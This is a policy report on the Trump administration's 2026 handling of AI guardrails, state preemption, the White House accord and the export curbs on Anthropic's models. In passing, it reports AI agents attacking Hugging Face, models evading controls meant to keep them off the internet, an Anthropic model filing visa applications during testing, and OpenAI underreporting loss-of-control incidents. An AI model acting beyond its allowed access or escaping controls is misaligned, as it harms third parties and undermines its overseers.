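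The theory is flawed because the commission accepts that a company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by being truthful about what its model is designed to do. A company in Colorado could then obey both governments by adjusting its model to follow state law and telling users it had done so, which would make it hard to argue that the two laws conflict.

Two advocacy groups attacked the proposal more directly. EPIC (2026) argued that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive and that the commission has no authority to preempt state laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that the commission cannot displace state laws that Congress has left in place (EFF, 2026). It added that letting the government judge which AI answers are accurate enough would violate the First Amendment. That power should worry even people with no interest in state AI laws, because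 a president with different politics could use it to declare other answers inaccurate.

The commissioners had voted 2–0 only to ask for public comments, which were due by 31 July (Arnold & Porter (2026)). Even a final policy statement would tell companies only how the commission reads its own statute. It would not have the force of a regulation, and a judge could read the statute differently.

### The request for a bill, and what it exempted

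In March 2026, Trump's advisers delivered the recommendation to Congress that he had requested. The order had barred them from proposing to preempt lawful state rules on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on how state governments buy and use AI. They could add other exemptions.

The order exempts child safety laws only from the recommendation to Congress, although ZwillGen described child safety as carved out of the federal preemption efforts. Nothing in the order stops the litigation task force from challenging a child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one.

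Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended the state's ban on nude images partly because people had used AI tools to make sexual abuse material of children. The Justice Department still filed on xAI's side. The department could answer that the ban also covers images of adults, and that it was defending free speech rather than the images. But a parent who had heard that Trump's order protected child safety laws would probably not have expected the filing.

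### What the states did

States kept passing AI laws after the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act less than two weeks after Trump signed the order. Illinois passed a frontier safety law in 2026, and by October Massachusetts legislators were negotiating one that might require independent evaluations of AI models. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* for the Associated Press that states were regulating AI more and more six months after the order. The states' new bills dealt with how chatbots treat children, how employers use AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe.

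The bills had become narrower, though. Legislators had dropped some of their broader plans, including ones to hold developers responsible for bias. Levy attributes this to governors, who had vetoed or otherwise stopped earlier bills because the bills seemed too hard on the industry. That would have pushed legislators towards narrower bills even without Trump's order.

White House officials also called legislators in Republican states to get them to change AI bills, according to Axios, which compared the approach to whack-a-mole. The order did not mention such calls, but they may have worked better than anything in it, because Republican legislators have more reason than California Democrats to listen to Trump's staff and can drop a bill without a court ruling. The effect of the calls is hard to measure because quietly weakening a bill after a phone call leaves less of a record than a lawsuit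 does.

Republican governors had objected to the ten-year moratorium in 2025 because they wanted to protect children and their states' right to legislate. EPIC noted that forty attorneys general from both parties also opposed it. Their objection applies to the order too, since Trump was trying to use agencies and courts to achieve some of what the Senate had rejected 99 to 1.

These officials were open to federal rules. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). An attorney general can support federal action and still want to keep the state's own laws, particularly while Congress has nothing to replace them with.

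Five days later, the federal attorney general, Todd Blanche, disagreed. He said of new AI laws, "We don't need it", arguing that existing law was enough (Charles (2026), in *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). His view matters more than most because his department was meant to take states to court.

### After the interview

Trump's campaign against state AI laws did not visibly change after the interview aired on 8 November. He did not revoke or narrow the order, though he could have done either with a signature. The Justice Department did not publicly withdraw from the Colorado case or retract its filing in Minnesota. By early December, there was also no sign of escalation, such as a new federal lawsuit against a state.

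Lawsuits take time to prepare, so the lack of new ones in four weeks is weak evidence that Trump had softened. The lack of any retreat is somewhat better evidence that he had not, because retreating would have been easy and would have helped him with the Democrats he had just offered to work with. It is also possible that nobody in the administration connected his remark with the order, since he said he didn't mind guardrails and the order concerns who may write them.

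The Justice Department created a second AI task force around this time, which is easy to confuse with the one Trump ordered in 2025. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported it on 6 November, the day CBS taped the interview. Its job is to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to work with the White House's Super Intelligence Force. It targets people who misuse AI, not states that regulate it, so the department could run both task forces without contradicting itself. The new one cannot be a response to the interview, which had not yet aired.

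On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, had attacked the platform over two and a half days. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

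He also accused OpenAI of misleading the public about safety (AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). According to the complaint, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives the fullest account of the case. In August, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and said it was strengthening its safeguards.

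Bonta wants the court to order changes at the company, according to AP's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 for each one. The fines alone might matter little to a company of its size. They would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities he sued, but it could also count violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more, because it would be a binding guardrail on a frontier developer, obtained by a state.

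No federal response to the suit had become public by early December. Xinhua mentions none, and the administration did not announce that it would join the case on OpenAI's side, as it had done for xAI in Colorado. This is weak evidence of a softer attitude towards the states, because the cases are different. Bonta sued under California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to all businesses. Trump's order is aimed at state AI laws, and the plan his advisers sent to Congress in March would have left consumer protection to the states. Blanche also thinks existing law is enough, so it would be awkward for him to object when a state relies on it.

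Other states had already taken this approach. On 14 October the attorneys general of eight states filed coordinated lawsuits accusing OpenAI of marketing its products as safe while rushing its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*). The lawsuits relied on ordinary laws against deceptive trade practices, and the FRONTIER Act would leave general laws like these in place.

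## What Trump has meant by "guardrails"

Trump talked about AI guardrails several times in 2026 before telling CBS in November that he didn't mind them. In July he said AI needed some, and in September he wrote that the only one it needed was a strong president. Whether his November remark was a reversal depends on which earlier statement it is compared with and what he meant by "guardrails" each time.

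### Five things the word can cover

A statutory duty is a rule that a legislature passes and a court can enforce, such as California's requirement in SB 53 that developers report safety incidents. Companies have to follow it even if they disagree with it, and it stays in force after the officials who wrote it leave office.

A technical standard is an agreed method for building or testing a system. For example, engineers might settle on a test of whether a model resists shutdown. Companies can ignore a standard unless a law or contract requires them to follow it.

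A company can also make promises about its AI. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct under which its AI must never resist correction or shutdown, according to The New Daily's *Trump: Only AI safeguard needed is 'high IQ president'* (2026). Microsoft can change this code. States can sue a company that misleads the public about its promises, as several have sued OpenAI, but such lawsuits don't stop a company from promising less.

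Prosecuting people after harm occurs relies on existing laws. It may deter those who fear punishment, but prosecutors cannot act against dangerous conduct that is legal.

Under presidential discretion, the president's officials decide case by case whether to step in, using powers the executive branch already has. They can act within days, even against a danger that no legislator foresaw. But companies can't tell in advance what will trigger action, and a president who doesn't believe in a danger can do nothing about it.

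These can overlap, since a statute can make a standard compulsory or give the president new powers. But a person can want one and oppose another. The head of an AI company, for example, might promise to test its models and still lobby against a law requiring the same tests. Congress mainly needs to know whether Trump would accept a duty written into law.

### The interviews of February and June

On 4 February, Tom Llamas of NBC News asked Trump whether he would be to blame if AI harmed humanity, and mentioned that some AI chief executives wanted guardrails. "Everything's on me as president," Trump replied, according to NBC's transcript (2026). He predicted great benefits for jobs, medicine and the military, and "probably some bad too".

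He didn't name any limit, so the statement doesn't fit any of the five senses. Taking personal responsibility may suggest a preference for discretion, though a president can also do it by signing a law. Trump had set few limits of his own at the time. He revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025 and did not issue a fuller one until June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

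He was more specific on 18 June, when Marc Caputo asked him in an interview for The Axios Show whether AI was a weapon. Trump said it could be if people used it improperly, but that the good far outweighed the bad. "We are going to find the bad and we're going to stop it," he said (the Axios interview transcript, 2026).

Trump gave the example of Anthropic, saying that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might have been a threat to national security a week earlier but had since responded responsibly to a government request. Trump attributed that response to "tremendous liability" and added that people "get put in prison immediately for that". He didn't say what "that" was or which law it broke. The threat to jail an AI executive that he described in November may have come from the same dispute.

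In this case, officials relied mostly on their own discretion, backed by the threat of prosecution. By Trump's account, they disliked what Anthropic was doing and asked it to change, and the company complied because refusing would have been worse for it. He did not describe Anthropic harming anyone.

Caputo also asked about the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Trump said he would consider using it on AI but wasn't sure he had to. He also said he didn't want to shut Anthropic down, because the United States was beating China.

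Trump also said the government had learned of the problem because a competitor that was also a part owner had "turned Anthropic in". If that is right, it shows a weakness of relying on discretion, because officials can only stop what they know about. Under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, a developer has to report its own critical incidents. Without such a duty, the government may depend on a rival with its own reasons to complain.

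### "As little as possible" in July

In an Oval Office interview on 2 July, Joe Kernen of CNBC asked Trump whether Chinese AI was catching up and whether he was considering new restrictions on technology. Kernen may have been asking about keeping American technology out of China, but Trump replied more generally that "you need some guard rails", although "you want to do as little as possible" (CNBC's transcript, 2026).

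He then explained that when the government saw a "bad player" and a little danger, "we stop the player quickly and effectively", and that it had recently done so. He didn't name the player. Subramanian's Bloomberg story the next day, *Trump says he wants AI guardrails, but 'as little as possible'*, discussed the remark alongside the June clash with Anthropic. The Commerce Department had required the company to get permission before giving any foreign national access to two of its new models, and Anthropic had disabled them. By the time of the interview, the government had eased the restrictions on one model and lifted them on the other.

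Trump was very likely referring to Anthropic, since he had told Axios much the same story two weeks earlier. The guardrails he described in July were therefore a matter of presidential discretion, at least as far as he explained them. The phrase "some guard rails" could also cover a law, which he didn't rule out to Kernen, but his only example was an action against one company.

How much regulation "as little as possible" allows depends on the goal. Someone who wanted to prevent any AI-assisted attack on a power grid might think that even the minimum had to be extensive. Trump didn't say what the guardrails should achieve. He went straight on to the need to compete, so he probably meant that they should burden American companies very little.

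### The September dispute over slowing down

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could lead to human extinction in the fairly near future. His warning spread widely online. Coxon argued that companies were building a mind at or above the human level without understanding what it wanted or how it thought, according to Superville and Tang's Associated Press report, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He called for international rules and industry self-regulation, and hoped that people working on AI in China would also agree to slow down.

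David Sacks, who had helped draft the White House's March framework, and others in Silicon Valley accused Coxon of coordinating with nonprofit groups that Republicans consider hostile to the industry. Coxon said he had acted on his own, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). The accusation matters for judging Coxon's independence, but it has little bearing on whether his warning was right.

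The warning became harder to dismiss as the work of activists on Saturday 12 September, when Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. He proposed a three-step framework to allow more time for managing the risks. His two main reasons were that AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that Amodei worried such a swarm could, in six to twelve months, take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or more.

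Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported a coordinated slowdown, although they compete with Amodei and with each other. More than 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a statement supporting one. But the executives may have wanted different guardrails. The Associated Press described them as wanting more government oversight, but in the passage it quoted, Altman asked for the government's help only with international coordination. A deal with China would not by itself impose a new duty on OpenAI in the United States.

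Sacks replied that the companies set the pace themselves and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. This is a fair challenge to an executive who calls slowing down urgent but continues at full speed. It's a less convincing argument against a law, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, and antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Even a lawful agreement wouldn't bind a company that refused to sign.

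Trump raised a different objection on 14 September, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would, if strongly implemented, drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). But if the rules would ruin these companies, the executives were asking to lose money, which is some evidence that they meant what they said. It would be more reasonable to suspect that they wanted rules their smaller rivals couldn't afford. Philip Morris, the biggest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation, and competitors complained that it would lock in the company's lead. But that suspicion requires the rules to be good for the big companies, and Trump was claiming that the rules would bankrupt them.

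Trump's one prominent ally in the industry was Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who thinks people exaggerate the risks of AI. When Trump phoned him during a podcast recording, the two agreed that there was too much alarmism. Huang may well believe this, but Nvidia would also sell fewer chips if AI development slowed.

House leaders of both parties were no more precise about guardrails than Trump. Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" and one big meeting with the industry, but did not want to sacrifice America's lead over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the top House Democrat, wanted Congress to act immediately to slow development, and criticised Republican leaders for letting members go home for the last part of September. Superville and Tang noted that neither had offered concrete steps.

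### What Trump said in September

Trump first responded on Sunday 13 September at the Irish Open, a golf tournament at his resort in Doonbeg. A reporter asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he said, but he blamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen" and added that "whoever wins AI wins".

Superville and Tang took this as an acknowledgment that AI needed some regulation, but Trump's "we can" means only that guardrails are possible. He seemed to mention them mainly to get to his complaint about the people asking for them, and he didn't specify what kind he meant beyond "this and that."

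The next day, in a series of Truth Social posts, Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX", and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China. He called people who warned of AI's harms "treasonous" and "traitors" (Walker 2026, *Trump Claims the Only AI "Guardrail" Needed Is Himself*). In another post he said the concerns existed only because the United States was so far ahead, and wrote, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" He said the only control or guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

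This was the clearest definition of "guardrails" he gave all year. It limits the word to the president's discretion, since "only" excludes the other four senses. But he didn't keep to that definition even in that day's posts. He wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!", which brings back prosecution and whatever existing laws let agencies do. He also claimed that his administration had stopped AI "people", naming Amodei, from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and would continue to stop them.

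So even at his most hostile, Trump thought that AI companies should be restrained and that he should be the one to do it. He did not explain how this fitted with calling the danger a hoax. He may have considered the end of humanity a fantasy but taken cyberattacks and other misuse seriously, which would explain the June action against Anthropic. But the post that called AI's takeover of the world a hoax said the same of "all other things bad". Read literally, that would leave nothing for a strong president to guard against, but the phrase was more likely careless writing than a considered view.

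Aides had reportedly pressed Trump to give a prime-time address announcing AI regulations, according to Raw Story's *'Traitors beware': Trump goes berserk at dire calls to address existential threat* (2026). Raw Story is a liberal site and was repeating a report from elsewhere, so this is weak evidence. But Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, had said publicly on 13 September that he expected officials to meet that week to discuss the next steps on AI. He thought Trump would also want to hear from members of Congress.

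Stan reported that Vice President Vance and Johnson backed Trump after the posts. Johnson's support was in some tension with his call for guardrails that weekend, unless he also thought existing powers might be enough.

On 21 September, Trump said that robots would not be attacking humans any time soon and mocked people who had predicted that everyone would be dead (Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026)). He also promised to speed up "super intelligence". Eight days later he announced the September accord, a voluntary agreement with the leaders of AI companies. This report classes the accord as a company's promise, a kind of guardrail that his 14 September post had excluded.

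### Was November a reversal?

Trump's November remarks were a real change from his posts of 14 September. In those posts, he had put "guardrails" in mocking quotation marks and said that AI needed none apart from himself. Eight weeks later he said that he didn't mind them. He had also called the danger a hoax, but in November he called the risks manageable, which implies that they exist. He had described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy, and then said he was open to working on limits with Democrats, whose House leader had been demanding action.

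Trump's November remarks differed much less from his CNBC interview in July. Both times he accepted guardrails in a few words, named no rule, and worried about competition. He went further in one respect in July, when he said "you need" guardrails, than in November, when he said only that he didn't mind them. But his July phrase "as little as possible" would rule out any burden beyond the minimum, while his November condition about China would allow a good deal more, at least on paper.

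Trump's offer to work with Democrats on safeguards was new. Their power after the election lies in Congress, so working with them would normally mean passing a law. This is the best evidence that he had moved towards safeguards required by law. But Reuters paraphrased that part of the interview, and he could also consult Democrats about a voluntary agreement or an executive order. It is therefore unclear what kind of guardrails he meant when he said "I don't mind guardrails."

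The setting may explain some of the difference. Trump gave mild answers in July and November, when an interviewer asked him a fairly calm question that mentioned China. In September he was responding to a week of headlines about extinction, with an election coming and AI already unpopular with many voters. His mood may have changed while his view stayed much the same. That would also explain why he signed up to an accord so soon after denouncing the people who wanted limits.

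Trump had already accepted one kind of guardrail in the accord, five weeks before the vote, which also counts against the idea that losing the election changed his mind. The defeat may still explain why he mentioned Democrats, since he needed them much less while Republicans expected to keep Congress.

In November, Trump seems to have taken back what he wrote in September and returned to roughly his July position, with an added offer to Democrats. Calling this a "reversal" suggests that he went from opposing AI laws to supporting them, but his statements don't show that. He didn't endorse a specific duty for AI developers in any of them.

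The examples Trump gave of guardrails were nearly always of his own administration intervening, usually against Anthropic. If he still means that by guardrails, he would find the FRONTIER Act hard to like, because it would limit his discretion as well as put new duties on companies.

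## The September accord and government action case by case

Before Trump told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails, his administration had put pressure on AI companies without any new law from Congress. In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models. In September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In the interview, Trump described a third case, a threat to jail an AI executive he did not name.

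### The accord of 29 September 2026

Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on Truth Social the day he hosted the companies, according to *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). He signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which had published its draft code of conduct two weeks earlier, did not sign.

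Each company promised to put controls on its models, set up an internal team to monitor them, hire an external auditor to judge whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the findings. The White House later said the controls should keep models from getting into "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI's agents had gotten into Hugging Face's systems in this way in July.

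Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Public companies hire their own financial auditors too, and Arthur Andersen kept approving Enron's accounts until shortly before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a board to inspect auditing firms and punish bad ones, but nobody has that job under the accord. The minimum standards the companies have promised for January are also internal, so each company may largely decide what its auditor checks.

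The accord has no penalty for companies that break their promises, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) pointed out. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). But people can sue when the government violates the Constitution. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump also expected the companies to police each other.

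Laws against deceiving the public could apply to a company that claimed to have passed an audit it had failed, but not to one that openly left the accord.

### What has happened under the accord

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Clayton chairs the force and helps run a working group on the accord.

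The force soon told the companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products, although reporting incidents to the government is not one of the accord's four steps. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the demand as a rare attempt by this administration to exert power over AI developers. The force made the demand because of an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but the passage quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) does not mention a penalty.

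On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. Stan, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

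The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the force met the six companies. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to have their board committees meet. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside it had finished assessing a model.

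### The case for the accord and against it

Zuckerberg argued that several layers of auditing and control would help the public trust that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate, including on safety (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press, 2026).

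The accord also started quickly. The six companies had a text within weeks of the September dispute over slowing down, while the FRONTIER Act had been in the House since July without a vote. If the audits go well, Congress could copy what worked. The signatories allowed for this, writing that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

Critics doubted that the companies would restrain themselves when it cost them money. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, objected to relying so heavily on self-policing and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told the Associated Press that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating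 ambition*, summarised the terms for Axios as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

The December deadlines partly address the complaint that the accord was vague, but they don't make it enforceable. The accord may also have changed less than its six signatures suggest, since the companies had already done or promised some of what it describes. Even Amodei, who signed it, said how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

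Earlier on the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". He evidently didn't consider the accord a guardrail. So when he accepted the word in November, he may have been applying it to something he had already signed.

### The June curbs on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 2 June Trump signed an order on AI security that let developers voluntarily share their most capable models with the government. Fortune (2026) reported that he had cancelled a signing in May because he disliked an earlier version. The June version explicitly created no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. It also gave the government no power to stop a company from launching a product, the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in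 *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*.

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an "is-informed" letter. The department normally publishes the technologies that need an export licence, but it uses is-informed letters to tell one company privately that a particular export needs one.

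The power most likely comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The act lets the department require a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but the letter to Anthropic was unprecedented because it covered every foreign national. That included people inside the United States, since export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's country. A French engineer in San Francisco, for example, would have needed a licence to use Fable 5.

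The government did not publish its reasons. Anthropic said that officials were worried about jailbreaks, ways to get around a model's safety controls, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. According to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, Reuters obtained the letter and reported a fear that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. The two accounts are compatible, since a foreign spy might need a jailbreak to make a model help with an attack. But if other companies' models had the same weaknesses, the danger alone doesn't explain why the government restricted only Anthropic's.

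Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers, including Americans, within a day or so (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). The rule was about foreigners, but the company probably had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign nationals. Senior technical staff from Anthropic then met Commerce officials.

Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Trump had promised not to license AI, but in placing curbs on the company he was using something close to a licence.

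In late June the government let some approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for "the Mythos or Fable models" (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Subramanian reported at the time that the government had lifted the curbs on Fable 5 and only eased those on Mythos 5, but the letter covers both. *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, also records the end of the 18-day curbs on both models.

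### The threat of jail

Trump told "60 Minutes" that someone had reported a leader of a major AI company to "us" for "doing something bad with AI". According to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Jail Warning Changed Unnamed AI Company Leader's Behavior* (2026), he said that "we" called the person and that the warning worked. IBTimes UK's *Trump Recounts Asking an AI Executive if He Liked Orange* (2026) reports that, in Trump's account, the executive was asked on the call whether he liked orange, the colour of many American prison uniforms. Trump offered the story as an example of how law enforcement could deal with AI risks.

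The only confirmed fact is that Trump told this story. He did not name the executive, the company or the caller, explain what the executive had done, or mention an investigation. The threat of jail suggests that the call came from the Justice Department, which prosecutes federal crimes. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Trump's June order directed the department to use existing criminal law against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The order makes a call from prosecutors plausible but doesn't show that it happened.

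The "bad player" Trump mentioned in July was very likely Anthropic, and the November executive may have been Amodei. The November story and the one Trump told Axios about Anthropic in June both include a tip to the government, talk of prison, and better behaviour afterwards. A legal link is also possible, because deliberately breaking an export licence requirement is a federal crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

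But the link doesn't fit the order of events in Trump's story. Anthropic's models needed no export licence before 12 June, so releasing them earlier could not have broken that rule, and the company cut off everyone once it received the letter. An official might have warned Amodei against ignoring the letter, but Trump described a call about something the executive had already done. Trump also withheld the name in November, which is odd because he had named Amodei freely in June and in his posts of 14 September. He was probably retelling the June episode with more drama, though he could have meant someone else.

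### How these cases differ from a statute

Anthropic had little warning of the June curbs. Its models needed no export licence when it released them, and Trump's order of 2 June had created no licensing requirement. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would set out companies' duties in advance and give them up to a year to publish their safety frameworks.

The government did not become much more open after June. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release and decided to share it only with selected companies, according to Forlini (2026). In September a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials could publish the standard that a model has to meet and still keep the details of jailbreaks secret, which is reasonable because those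 details could help attackers.

Equal treatment is another problem. In February the Department of War had named Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. The public can't check whether this is true without knowing what the officials found or whether they looked for it in other companies' models. The FRONTIER Act would also treat companies differently by giving the biggest developers more duties, but it would identify them by revenue and spending, which officials can't adjust to target a company they dislike.

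The secret framework could disadvantage companies that haven't been accused of wrongdoing. Fortune (2026) reported that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, didn't know whether they could submit their models for review. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Ropes & Gray had warned in June that a voluntary process could become one that companies felt they had to follow.

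Anthropic would have had a hard time appealing. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Anthropic could still have argued that the letter violated the Constitution or went beyond the 2018 act, but not simply that the decision was arbitrary. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to put their findings in writing and defend them in court.

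An executive who gets a threatening phone call has even less to appeal. He could demand evidence and a jury if prosecutors charged him, but if he gives in to the call, no judge considers whether he did anything illegal. The accord doesn't raise this problem because a company that objects to its terms can leave.

A later president could abandon the accord and the task force on the first day in office, whereas a law like the FRONTIER Act would stay in force until Congress repealed it. A president could enforce the law weakly, but state attorneys general could opt in to enforce it themselves.

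The export power will also remain after Trump leaves office, because it comes from a statute. Congress gave officials broad discretion in 2018, probably without frontier AI in mind, and Trump's officials used it to impose the June curbs. A future president could send the same kind of letter to xAI or Meta.

Discretion also has the advantage of speed. Lutnick restricted two models with one letter and lifted the restrictions with another less than three weeks later. Congress would have needed far longer to pass a law about the same danger, and longer still to repeal it if it turned out to be a mistake. But a statute can allow fast action and still require officials to explain it. The FRONTIER Act would keep some of this speed by letting the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

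### Why a president might oppose rules and still intervene

A general rule burdens every company, including those that would have behaved well without it, while a single intervention mostly burdens its target. Someone who thinks that few AI companies are dangerous, and that officials can spot them in time, could sensibly oppose general rules but support individual interventions. The White House argued against broad rules in its fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which praised Trump for removing Biden's AI policies and for the December 2025 order against costly state laws. Ten days later, his administration restricted Anthropic.

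The position depends on officials finding out about dangers, if only from a competitor's tip, and judging them well. Intervening also does more harm than the position assumes, because other companies have to guess what might bring them a similar letter. Mayer Brown thought the June action raised uncertainty for cloud-computing companies as well as AI developers. A company that doesn't know where the limit is may hold back a safe product, or build a dangerous one because nobody has told it not to.

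Another, less flattering explanation is that intervening case by case lets Trump keep the power to decide whom to punish and whom to forgive, while a statute would limit him as well as the companies. His statement in September that AI needed only a strong president is consistent with both this explanation and a sincere belief that he would use the power well.

Opposing broad rules can lead to harsher interventions. Just Security warned in June that without wider safety regulations, the Commerce Department might be limited to private, one-off directives. If Congress had required developers to test for jailbreaks and fix serious ones, officials could have ordered Anthropic to repair the weakness. Instead they used an export law, and customers everywhere, including in the United States, lost both models.

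## The condition that rules must not put America behind China

In November Trump accepted guardrails on one condition, that they not leave the United States far behind China. The same worry had been behind his case against regulation earlier in the year. He has never set the argument out in steps, but it seems to run like this:

1. Whichever country leads in AI wins.
2. The United States leads, but China is only about a year behind.
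3. China has no guardrails.
4. Guardrails slow down the country that adopts them.
5. So American guardrails must be slight.

He also told CBS that the race was only between the United States and China, according to *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), a Global Times article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

The conclusion also assumes that anything beyond slight guardrails would delay the United States by more time than it can spare. A country with a year's lead would still be ahead after a week's delay. The argument therefore depends on how long the lead is and how much a given rule would shorten it.

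### Whether the leader wins

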